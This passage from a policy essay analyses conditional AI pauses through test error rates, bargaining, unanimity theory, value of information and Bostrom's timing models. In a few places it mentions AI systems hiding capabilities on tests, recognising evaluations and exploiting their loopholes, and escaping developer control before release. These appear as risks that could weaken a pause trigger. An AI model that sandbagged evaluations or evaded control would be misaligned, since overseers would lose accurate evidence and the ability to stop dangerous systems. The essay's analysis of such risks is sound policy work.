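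The caution-favouring side cares mainly about misses, and would tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 40% if the hit rate were 90%. The acceleration-favouring side cares mainly about false alarms, and would tolerate a hit rate as low as 61% if the false-alarm rate were 5%. Negotiators could therefore find it easier to reach a deal by trading one kind of error for the other.

A test with a numerical score makes such a trade possible. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) point out in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* that when a medical test's results fall on a continuous scale, doctors can choose the cut-off that suits their goals. Lowering the cut-off for a positive result catches more real cases but gives more false alarms.

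Suppose the test scores of dangerous and harmless models each follow a bell curve, with the same spread, and the running trigger is one possible cut-off. Each side, with its 20% threshold, would prefer a different cut-off.

| Cut-off, from highest to lowest | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Acceleration-favouring side's credence after an alarm | Caution-favouring side's credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
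| Acceleration-favouring side's ideal | 73% | 1% | 59% | 29% |
| Highest that both accept | 84% | 2.6% | 40% | 20% |
| Running example | 90% | 5% | 27% | 14% |
| Lowest that both accept | 93% | 7.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Caution-favouring side's ideal | 98% | 20% | 9% | 3% |

Neither side can have its ideal cut-off, because the other would refuse to sign. They can bargain between the two acceptable limits, and each will push towards its own end. Their thresholds are identical, and they disagree about the cut-off only because one side expects most alarms to be false and the other expects most to be real.

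Bargaining only helps if the test distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones well enough. In this example, dangerous models score on average 2.9 standard deviations higher than harmless ones. If the difference were less than about 2.5, no cut-off would be acceptable to both sides. The weak trigger considered earlier, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, corresponds to a difference of only 1.1.

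Distrust can also close the range, because each side judges a trigger by the error rates it believes. Suppose the designers announce a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the caution-favouring side suspects that the real hit rate is 80%, perhaps because a capable model could hide what it can do, its credence after no alarm is 24% and it refuses. If the acceleration-favouring side suspects that nervous examiners will raise the false-alarm rate to 10%, its credence after an alarm is about 16% and it refuses too. Neither suspicion is extreme, and neither side has changed its mind about AI. Better evidence about the test's accuracy could therefore help the sides agree as much as a better test would.

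This assumes that each side could otherwise have the policy it wants. The caution-favouring side usually can't. Like Karnofsky, it may expect no pause without the rule, in which case its condition about silence no longer applies. It might then accept a trigger with a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though that trigger would miss four out of five real dangers. The acceleration-favouring side would accept it too, since an alarm would raise its credence to 29%. The acceleration-favouring side would be in the same position if it expected the public to force an immediate pause. A side with poor alternatives will accept a rule that serves it badly, so its agreement is weak evidence that the trigger is a good one.

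### When the sides differ only in their values

The compromise argument assumes that the two sides disagree about how likely the danger is. Suppose instead that both put the chance at 20% but have different thresholds for pausing. One side wants to pause only above 50%, because it thinks an unnecessary pause causes as much harm as a needed one prevents. The other wants to pause above 1%, because it thinks a needed pause prevents 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes.

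The trigger from the running example now fails. An alarm would raise both sides' credence to 82%, which is enough for the side that favours acceleration to stop. Silence would lower it to 2.6%, which is still too high for the side that favours caution. For that side to go ahead, silence would have to divide its odds by about 25, which requires a hit rate above about 96%.

This may not require a better test, since the side that favours acceleration now tolerates false alarms much more readily. An alarm only has to multiply that side's odds of danger by four. Lowering the cut-off on the bell-curve test until the hit rate reached 97% would raise the false-alarm rate to about 15%. Both sides would then be 62% sure of danger after an alarm and 0.9% sure after silence, so both would accept the trigger. The same cut-off would fail in the running example, where the side that favours acceleration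 would be only 12% sure of danger after an alarm. Designers therefore have to know what the two sides disagree about before they set a trigger's standard of proof.

If the sides differ about both the danger and the values, the requirements multiply:

| The disagreement | Alarm must multiply the acceleration-favouring side's odds by more than | Silence must divide the caution-favouring side's odds by more than | Lowest possible hit rate | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
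|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only: credences 2% and 60%, both thresholds 20% | 12.25 | 6 | 83% | 8.2% |
| Values only: both credences 20%, thresholds 50% and 1% | 4 | 24.75 | 96% | 25% |
| Both: credences 2% and 60%, thresholds 50% and 1% | 49 | 148.5 | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Accurate tests can therefore bridge a moral disagreement only up to a point. Someone who thinks disaster is 20% likely and would accept at most a 0.1% risk would need a trigger that misses no more than about one danger in 250. Someone who would accept no risk at all could never sign, because every real trigger can miss something. A person who also thinks disaster is 20% likely, but would go ahead at any risk up to 95%, would need a false-alarm rate below 1.3%. How large such thresholds really are is partly a moral question and partly an empirical one, and the two sides may be closer together or further apart than in these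 examples.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In the running example, both sides sign while expecting opposite results. This looks like a bet, and two people who bet against each other are not usually said to agree.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, explains why agreement between people with different values and beliefs might count for little. The Pareto principle says that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin thought the principle should not apply when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, which he called spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life swept away, and expect the bridge to do this by bringing a flood of foreign goods and technology. The rest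 want to keep the old way of life, and expect the bridge to change little beyond adding some convenience. They can't all be right about what the bridge will do. Mongin concludes that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a simpler example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

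Mongin considers counting unanimous preferences only when people agree on which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. By that standard, the agreement in the running example is spurious, since one side thinks danger is less likely than safety and the other thinks it is more likely. The agreement between the two sides that differ only in their values would count, provided that both rank a harmless advance above a pause and a pause above a disaster. This is awkward for the compromise argument, which presents the disagreement as mainly about probabilities, because Mongin trusts unanimity least when people disagree about probabilities.

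Mongin does not think the repair works in every case, because people may have private information. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. If each draws a white ball, each will think the other's is probably black, so both will say that they have more likely drawn an odd number of white balls than an even number. Anyone who hears both answers can infer that both balls are white, so the number is even. The two people would see their mistake if they told each other what they had drawn. AI companies often know things about their own models that outsiders do not, so the parties to a pause could also agree on a mistaken judgement, which is a reason to share test results before they sign.

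Mongin asks whether an outside observer should regard a unanimous preference as good for society. He distinguishes this from the democratic principle that people should get what they unanimously decide, and doubts that spurious unanimity seriously undermines that principle. Companies or states that sign a conditional pause are making a decision, so they may be bound by it whatever their reasons. His objection applies instead to the claim that the rule must be good policy because both sides support it.

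*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers a less demanding way to tell real agreement from a bet. It compares two trades that look the same mathematically. In one, Alice and Bob swap fruit because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, which Ann thinks has a two-thirds chance and Bill a one-third chance. Both trades leave both people happier, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while nobody can be mistaken about preferring apples.

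They don't want to rule out every deal between people with different beliefs. Agnes, an entrepreneur, gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but can't face risking her own savings. Barry, an investor, gives it a 30% chance and is willing to put up the $1 million in exchange for half the profit. Their beliefs differ widely, yet the deal does not depend on the difference, because it would still suit both of them if Barry came to share Agnes's optimism. An agreement passes the no-betting test if it meets two conditions:

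1. Everyone it affects prefers it to the alternative, given their own beliefs and values.
2. There is at least one belief that, if they all held it, would still lead them all to prefer it.

The trigger in the running example meets both conditions. With a threshold of 20%, it is better than both going ahead and pausing now for any shared credence between about 1.4% and 70%, so both sides would want the rule whether they agreed the danger was 10% likely or 50% likely. A mediator could check the second condition without asking either side for its true credence, because it depends only on the thresholds and the test's error rates.

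A version of the deal that really was a bet would fail, because no shared estimate of the trigger's chance of firing could make both sides want it. Suppose one person wants AI development halted to protect his job, another wants it to continue whatever happens, and neither cares about the danger. Without a deal, they face a political fight with an even chance of ending in a halt. The opponent of AI thinks the trigger has a 56% chance of firing, and the supporter thinks it has a 6.7% chance, so both prefer the trigger to the fight. But if they agreed on the chance, only the opponent would gain from the deal if it was above 50%, and only the supporter if it was below.

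Unlike this pair, the two sides of the compromise argument both want a pause if the danger is real and progress if it is not. Any trigger they both accept will pass the no-betting test if they agree on the trigger's error rates, the side favouring caution has the higher credence that the danger is real, and that side's threshold for pausing is no higher than the other's. Each side would then still sign if it adopted the other's credence.

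The example also passes a stricter test. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) imagine a father asking his daughter whether she is trading in good faith with someone she thinks is wrong. They propose that each person should believe a deal benefits everyone involved. In their example of a failure, Ada plans to work 16 hours a day for three years on a company that she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Her investor thinks the chance is 30%. He is glad to fund her but would tell his own daughter not to do what Ada is doing. In the running example, 2% and 60% both lie between 1.4% and 70%, so each side can honestly tell the other that the rule is good for them.

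These results depend on the strong assumption that people agree on the list of possible outcomes. Gilboa and his colleagues acknowledge that adding an outcome can change the verdict. Someone who thinks an AI system might deceive its examiners has a different list from someone who has never considered it. The test was also designed for voluntary trades, mainly in financial markets. For decisions a country makes as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants, Gilboa and his colleagues point to earlier work by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler that averages people's probabilities and values. The trigger in the example would also be acceptable under that approach, since any average of 2% and 60% falls inside the range.

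Another difficulty is that many people have no single credence. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the definition may be too narrow for such people. Karnofsky, for instance, puts the chance of a world run by misaligned AI anywhere from 10% to 90%. If that were his range in the running example, part of it would lie above the 70% limit, and he couldn't say whether the trigger was worth accepting in place of an immediate pause.

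### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the underlying principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thought this helped keep societies stable and let people with different convictions show respect for one another. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggested that such agreements matter in democratic discussion as well as in law.

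Sunstein's idea concerns agreement on particular results, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is agreement on principles. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains both. Rawls hoped that people with different religious and moral beliefs could all support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Catholics might support them on the basis of natural law, and secular humanists on other grounds.

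A conditional pause needs Sunstein's kind of agreement, on particulars, because the principle that nobody should build very dangerous AI doesn't identify which systems to stop. Agreement on a specific test, a pass mark and a judge is much more useful, even if one side is thinking about people alive today and the other about the next million years.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted people worried about the immediate effects of AI to cooperate with people worried about its long-term effects, and they thought the opportunity might close as views hardened. They described an incompletely theorized agreement as a stopgap, best suited to cases where action is urgent and agreement on the underlying questions is far off. But people disagree about whether AI is urgent, and those who think it isn't may see no need for a stopgap. People who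 favour acceleration could easily object to a conditional pause on these grounds.

Stix and Maas also warn that a badly worded agreement may contain no real convergence, such as a pledge that AI developers should "ensure responsible AI development". The phrase "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", from the expert survey on pausing, has the same weakness. Sunstein's method works by moving people toward agreement on specifics, and a phrase like this lets them sign without agreeing on any.

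Even if both sides agree on a precise trigger for pausing, their original differences can still make them disagree about when to resume. After an alarm in the running example, both sides want to pause, but one is 27% sure of danger and the other is 96% sure. Suppose developers try to make the model safe and then run a new test that is as accurate as the trigger and independent of it. A single clean result would lower the acceleration-favouring side's estimate of the danger to about 4%, and that side would want to resume. The caution-favouring side would still be 74% sure of danger. A second clean result would lower that to 23%, and it would take a third to bring it below that side's 20% threshold.

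## What waiting for evidence gains and what it risks

With a 20% action threshold, both sides in the running example accept the trigger. How much each side gains depends on the losses it expects to avoid. A loss of 1 for an unnecessary pause and 4 for going ahead into danger would match that threshold. Each loss measures how much worse a person's choice turns out than the one she would have made with hindsight, so a pause that averts a real danger has a loss of zero.

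### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a person expects to do by deciding after seeing the evidence than by deciding now. Without the trigger, the side that favours acceleration goes ahead and expects to lose 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. If it follows the trigger, it loses 4 for a missed danger and 1 for a false alarm, so it expects to lose 0.02 × 0.1 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.057. The table gives the same calculation for both sides.

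| Expected loss from | Acceleration-favouring side | Caution-favouring side |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 0.08 | 2.40 |
| Pausing now | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Following the trigger | 0.057 | 0.26 |
| Deciding with perfect information | 0 | 0 |

The trigger therefore saves the acceleration-favouring side 0.023 and the caution-favouring side 0.14. Perfect information would save them 0.08 and 0.40, so the trigger gives each side about a third of that benefit.

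These are small gains, especially for the side that favours acceleration. If an unnecessary pause would last a year, the trigger is worth as much to that side as avoiding about 8 days of needless delay, and as much to its opponents as avoiding about 51 days. Tests that delayed harmless development by more than about 8 days would therefore remove the pro-acceleration side's reason to sign. Evidence is worth most to undecided people, who are not the people the compromise is meant for. Someone whose credence in danger was exactly 20% would gain 0.68, or about eight months.

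Free information can't make a rational person expect to do worse, because she can ignore it. But a conditional pause also commits her to act on it. A person with a credence of 1% expects to lose 0.04 by going ahead and about 0.054 under the conditional pause, because she would be pausing for alarms she thought were probably false. She would welcome the test results but refuse to commit to acting on them.

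### Decisions that nobody can undo

Economists have studied the value of information when one of the choices is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea now called quasi-option value, and Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

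Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now, or wait one period and decide then. Flooding now earns 1 in the first period. In the second period, a flooded valley is worth 5 if its wildlife turns out to be unimportant and −4 if the wildlife turns out to be precious, with equal chances. A planner who considers only the average second-period value, 0.5, values flooding now at 1.5 and waiting at 0.5, so she floods. But if researchers will have settled the question by the second period, waiting lets her flood only in the good case, which makes waiting worth 2.5 on average. The quasi-option value is the 2 by which she undervalued waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on developing now, which corrects the decision of a planner who ignores the chance to learn.

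The correction doesn't always change the decision, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. If flooding earned 3 in the first period, flooding now would be worth 3.5, and the planner should go ahead even though she could never get the valley back.

The case for pausing AI fits this pattern only in part. A government can lift a pause, while nobody can undo a catastrophe, but deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and roughly 60 million people die each year. The OECD similarly notes that the costs of environmental policy may be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use.

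Deaths during a pause accumulate year by year, so a government can limit them by ending the pause once the evidence is reassuring, whereas a catastrophe may come all at once. Suppose that research during a pause cuts the chance that the next step in AI development causes a catastrophe by a tenth each year, and that a year's delay carries a 0.1% chance of losing everything in some other way, such as a nuclear war. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe from the next step falls to about 1%. If a year's delay instead loses the equivalent of 1% of everything at stake, perhaps because the person deciding counts the deaths of people alive today, waiting stops being worthwhile at about 9%. These rates are assumptions, but they show that when both losses are irreversible, the decision still depends on how large each risk is.

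The prospect of better evidence does not always favour caution in the meantime. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, analyse a product that people consume over two periods and that may prove toxic. The damage appears in the second period and grows with the total amount consumed, as with asbestos. If scientists will know more by then, people have a reason to consume freely now and adjust later. They also have a reason to hold back, because they may choose much higher exposure after good news, which makes their future riskier.

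The prospect of better evidence favours holding back now only if a person's prudence is more than twice her risk aversion, where prudence measures how much extra she saves when her future becomes less certain. If her attitude to proportional gains and losses is the same at every level of wealth, she must be less averse to risk than someone who values every doubling of consumption equally. Gollier and his colleagues call such conditions restrictive but plausible, and find that adding an irreversibility constraint leaves the comparison basically unchanged. A negotiator who says "we will know more in five years" has therefore not yet given a reason either to pause during those years or to go ahead.

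### Learning by waiting or by building

In the dam example, the researchers learn about the wildlife whether or not anyone floods the valley. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. For example, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Quasi-option value favours delay when learning is independent, but when it is dependent, the need to learn strengthens the case for some development.

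For AI, the choice between these assumptions largely determines the answer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a new technology that can spread to every sector and grows faster than the old one, but may cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors that have already adopted it cannot switch back. They assume that learning is independent, so society learns just because time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

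Under these assumptions, the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster has become unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it strikes after 20 years on average and causes damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points, because faster growth makes a disaster worse and a short delay less important. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add that faster growth slows adoption only if the damages are large.

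With the running example's credences and the lower growth rate, their formula gives full adoption after about 14 years for the acceleration-favouring side and about 70 years for the caution-favouring side. Even people who think disaster very unlikely would adopt slowly by the AI industry's standards. One reason is that each year without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety in this example. If the trigger does not fire, the odds of danger fall by a factor of 9.5, and it would take 45 years without a disaster to lower them as much.

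Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. In the model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful.

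In the running example, a period of harmless AI is worth 1, a period of harmful AI is worth −4, and the second period counts almost as much as the first. A person who is 25% sure of harm would refuse to go ahead if she could learn nothing, because she expects to lose 0.25 per period. But if she can learn from the first period and stop if the AI is harmful, she also has a 75% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so she expects to be about 0.5 better off by going ahead. Being able to learn and stop raises the highest credence in harm at which she would go ahead from 20% to about 33%.

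If adoption is irreversible, she would not start at 25%. A limited rollout is worthwhile only up to a credence of about 23%, and a full one only up to about 11%. Someone who was 15% sure of harm would adopt about 70% of what was possible and then wait for news. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 prints cut-offs for pessimists that would be 50% and 27% here, but they do not follow from its own payoffs.)

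In his comparison below of the two ways of learning, optimists are people who would adopt AI if they expected to learn nothing, and pessimists are people who would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists adopt faster unless they are very pessimistic |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

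The two sides in the running example put the probability of danger at 2% and 60%. In Gans's model, neither would change its mind, with or without irreversibility. The argument that we must build to learn can persuade people near the threshold, but it gives someone at 60% no reason to go ahead.

Neither model closely matches a conditional pause. Acemoglu and Lensman model slower use of a technology whose capabilities keep growing regardless, whereas a pause would stop the growth itself. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities for later work. Gans considers harms such as job losses and misinformation, which a society can observe, survive and reverse. If the harm is human extinction, observing it comes too late to help.

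The case for a pause depends on how much developers have to build in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann consider this issue for development in general. If the first exploratory well reveals most of what there is to know, the need to learn justifies drilling only that well. An AI developer might likewise learn a great deal by training a stronger model and studying it in a secure facility, without releasing it. Gans thinks laboratory study works best where conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside. It works less well where people's reactions matter. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in tests and change behaviour only once many people use it. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes, are probably easier to study in containment than effects on society.

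A leading company also has a strategic reason to learn first and pause later. Supporters of the surgical pause want it to use up its lead over rivals on safety work, which *Pause For Thought* says it could in theory do without anyone else's agreement. It can use that lead only once, so it should pause when it can learn the most from its models.

This reasoning assumes that stronger models make the danger easier to understand. They may also make it harder to test for.

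### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers research published before December 2025 and recommends no particular policy.

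A conditional pause is one response to the dilemma, because it settles in advance how much evidence is enough. The dilemma remains, though, because the trigger can still lead to acting too early (a false alarm) or too late (a missed danger). In the running example, false alarms account for 0.049 of the 0.057 that the acceleration-favouring side expects to lose under the rule, and missed dangers account for 0.24 of the 0.26 that the caution-favouring side expects to lose.

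Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms such as AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that may arise from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. These future risks most worry the side that favours caution, and a pause trigger for them would be the hardest to calibrate.

They also report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. This undermines the claim that a later pause teaches more, because the more capable model researchers would then have may also be better at recognising that it is being studied.

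### Danger without warning

New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues note. The 90% hit rate in the running example holds only if a dangerous model shows the warning sign in time for someone to act. If there is a 30% chance that a real danger would come without warning, the trigger catches 90% of the remaining 70% of cases, so its effective hit rate is 63%.

If no alarm sounds, the caution-favouring side now puts the probability of danger at 37%, well above its 20% threshold, so it refuses to sign. It would expect to lose 0.91 under the rule, compared with 0.40 if it could pause now. The acceleration-favouring side would still accept, but only just, since its credence in danger after an alarm falls from 27% to 20.5%. Because real dangers set off fewer alarms, silence is less reassuring and a larger share of the alarms are false.

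The two sides still agree only if the chance of danger without warning is below about 6%. A better test could raise that limit, but not by much. If more than about one in six dangers gave no warning, even a perfect test for the rest would not satisfy the side that favours caution. So two people can agree on how well a test detects the capabilities it looks for and still disagree about the trigger, because they have different views on how suddenly AI will advance.

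This changes the argument about learning by building, because waiting for evidence can reduce protection even as the test improves. Suppose one more generation of models would raise the test's hit rate from 90% to 95%, but would also raise the chance of danger without warning from 5% to 15%. The effective hit rate would fall from 85.5% to about 81%. The side that favours caution needs about 84%, so it would go from accepting the rule to refusing it.

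A commenter on the anonymous 2023 essay in favour of conditional pauses objected that once AI is reliable enough to be an excellent general assistant, it may be only a small step from being an excellent chief executive. The economy might look much the same until shortly before that point, so economic milestones would give little warning. The commenter also thought a pause could come too late even if its trigger worked as intended, because better algorithms at another company, or hobbyists improving models that companies had already released, could soon bring someone else to the same level of capability.

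The essay's author replied that a conditional pause could fail in two main ways, apart from companies ignoring it. An AI system might escape its developer's control before release, or it might deliberately perform badly on the tests. The author thought both would be extremely difficult, probably beyond what a human could do in the same position, and called the chance that a model could do either before it could pass 10 of the 12 tasks METR then used "negligible". A pause that began at 10 tasks would therefore leave a margin of safety in case of surprises.

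To deal with progress elsewhere, the author proposed that developers keep monitoring the strongest models during the pause, tighten the controls as algorithms improve, and withdraw released models if users make them too capable. The last measure would rule out publishing the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, because published weights can't be recalled. The author added, correctly, that progress elsewhere would be just as much of a problem for an unconditional pause.

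The commenter agreed that wider safety margins would help, but asked whether a trigger with a proper margin shouldn't already have fired. On this view, an immediate pause is the conditional pause with the widest margin. The author replied that they seemed to agree roughly on what to do, though not on what to believe. The exchange dates from 2023, when models were much weaker. The author was confident that a system could not manipulate its tests, but that confidence seems less justified now that models are better at recognising tests.

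Widening the margin helps in the running example, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose the trigger responds to earlier, weaker signs, so that the chance of danger without warning falls from 30% to 3%. The effective hit rate rises to about 87%, and the caution-favouring side is willing to sign again. But more harmless models will also show the weaker signs, and the acceleration-favouring side will sign only if the false-alarm rate, which began at 5%, stays below about 7%. If the earlier trigger raised it to 15%, that side would be only 11% sure of danger after an alarm and would want to continue development.

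## How much of the disagreement is moral

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends who argue over whether a restaurant has live music disagree in belief, and a phone call will settle it. If one of them wants music with dinner and the other can't stand it, they disagree in attitude, and no fact about the restaurant will help. Stevenson thought most moral disputes mix the two. He also thought a dispute is over once people want the same thing done, even if their beliefs still differ, and a conditional pause is meant to end the dispute over AI development in this way.

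The running example treats the disagreement over AI as purely one of belief, since both sides have an action threshold of 20% and differ only in their estimates of the risk. We can test whether that is realistic by holding a person's estimate fixed, changing her ethics, and seeing whether the policy she should favour changes. If it does, her disagreement with the other side is at least partly moral. Nick Bostrom's work suits this test because he has analysed what would be lost by delay on both the impersonal and the person-affecting view.

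### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, reasoned mainly from the impersonal view. He argued that very advanced technology could let a vast number of people live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in getting there loses an enormous number of good lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed. He estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

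Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

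(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years at 3% a year, as they do in several of Bostrom's later models, the limit would be about 44% even with the 1,400 years. The model also leaves out the option of launching later.

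A second model adds that option. People die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, while safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about 8 months, and at 5% it is best not to wait. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk, and with slow progress waiting reduces the risk very little.

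In 2003 Bostrom thought that utilitarians who take the person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion. A rough calculation shows how far the two views can still differ over a short pause. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. On the person-affecting view, a one-year pause loses about 0.75% of what is at stake, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing everyone by more than about 0.75 of a percentage point. This holds even if the cures take years to arrive, since a pause would still postpone them by a year. On the impersonal view, if cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, or one in a billion.

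| A one-year pause cuts the risk by | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | Pause | Pause |
| 1 percentage point | Pause | Pause |
| Half a percentage point | Go ahead | Pause |
| One in a million | Go ahead | Pause |
| One in ten billion | Go ahead | Go ahead |

If a pause would reduce the risk by between one in a billion and 0.75 of a percentage point, the disagreement is moral, because two people could agree on everything the pause would achieve and still want opposite policies. Above that range, both views favour a pause, so people who still disagree must disagree about the facts.

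The person-affecting view supports pausing more often than Bostrom's tables suggest. He gets his 2.5% annual death rate by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but the actual rate today is less than a third of that. In his timing model, if the risk of launching falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best whenever that risk is below about 19%. With today's actual death rate, the threshold drops to about 6%. The difference matters most for short pauses, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

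### The threshold in the running example

The same arithmetic gives the 20% threshold for a three-year pause that has a one in eleven chance of removing the danger, if there is one. If AI is harmless, the pause leads to three more years of deaths, or about 2.25% of everyone alive. If AI would have killed everyone, the pause has a one in eleven chance of saving the other 97.75%, an expected gain of about 8.9%. The action threshold, *C* / (*C* + *H*), is therefore 2.25 / (2.25 + 8.9), or about 20%.

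On the impersonal view, the same needless pause loses only three billionths of the value at stake, while a needed pause still has a one-in-eleven chance of saving everything. The threshold is therefore about three in a hundred million, roughly six million times lower. The next table shows the results of the test in which only the ethics change.

| Credence in danger | Person-affecting view (threshold 20%) | Impersonal view (threshold about 0.000003%) |
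|---|---|---|
| 2% | Go ahead | Pause |
| 60% | Pause | Pause |

The choice between these two views determines which policy to favour if someone thinks disaster is unlikely, but makes no difference if they think it is likely. People who favour acceleration therefore need both to think disaster is unlikely and to have a reason to think delay is very bad, and they would change their minds if they gave up either belief.

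The caution-favouring side may be harder to persuade. If it holds the impersonal view, no real test could convince it that going ahead was better than pausing. The trigger's silence would have to divide this side's odds of danger by about 45 million, so the trigger could miss no more than roughly one danger in 48 million. Even if this side adopted its opponents' credence of 2%, a silent trigger would lower that only to 0.2%, still far above its threshold.

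A person whose ethics rule out going ahead can still sign a conditional pause, but only because she may not win an immediate one. She loses almost nothing from false alarms, and the trigger in the running example catches 90% of real dangers, so she values the rule at about 90% of an immediate pause of the same length. She should sign if she thinks her chance of winning an immediate pause without the rule is below 90%. Estimating that chance is a political judgement, so people who share her ethics may disagree about signing because their estimates differ. But she will push for the lowest cut-off she can get, and she will have a reason to replace the rule with an unconditional pause if the politics change. The other side should expect this when it decides how firmly to fix the "only if".

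The 20% threshold also depends on a factual assumption, that a pause would probably fail.

| Chance that a three-year pause removes the danger | Threshold on the person-affecting view | Threshold on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.25% | 3 in a billion |
| One in two | 4.4% | 6 in a billion |
| One in eleven | 20% | 3 in 100 million |
| One in fifty | 54% | 15 in 100 million |

If a three-year pause were sure to work, the 2% credence of the side that favours acceleration would be almost high enough to justify stopping now. Two people who care only about existing people could have risk thresholds for pausing of 4% and 54% because one expects much more from safety research. A disagreement about how much risk is tolerable may therefore look moral but really be about what researchers could do during a pause.

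Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. For the same three-year pause, counting only a person's own survival, the threshold would be about 2% for a healthy 20-year-old and about 65% for someone with a 5% chance of dying each year. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that a life past about seventy is already full. He thinks old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

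### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom's fuller models are closer to a conditional pause than his 97% figure suggests. In them, he separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate wait between its creation and its general release. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use its help, so he assumes safety progress is very rapid at first and then slows. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

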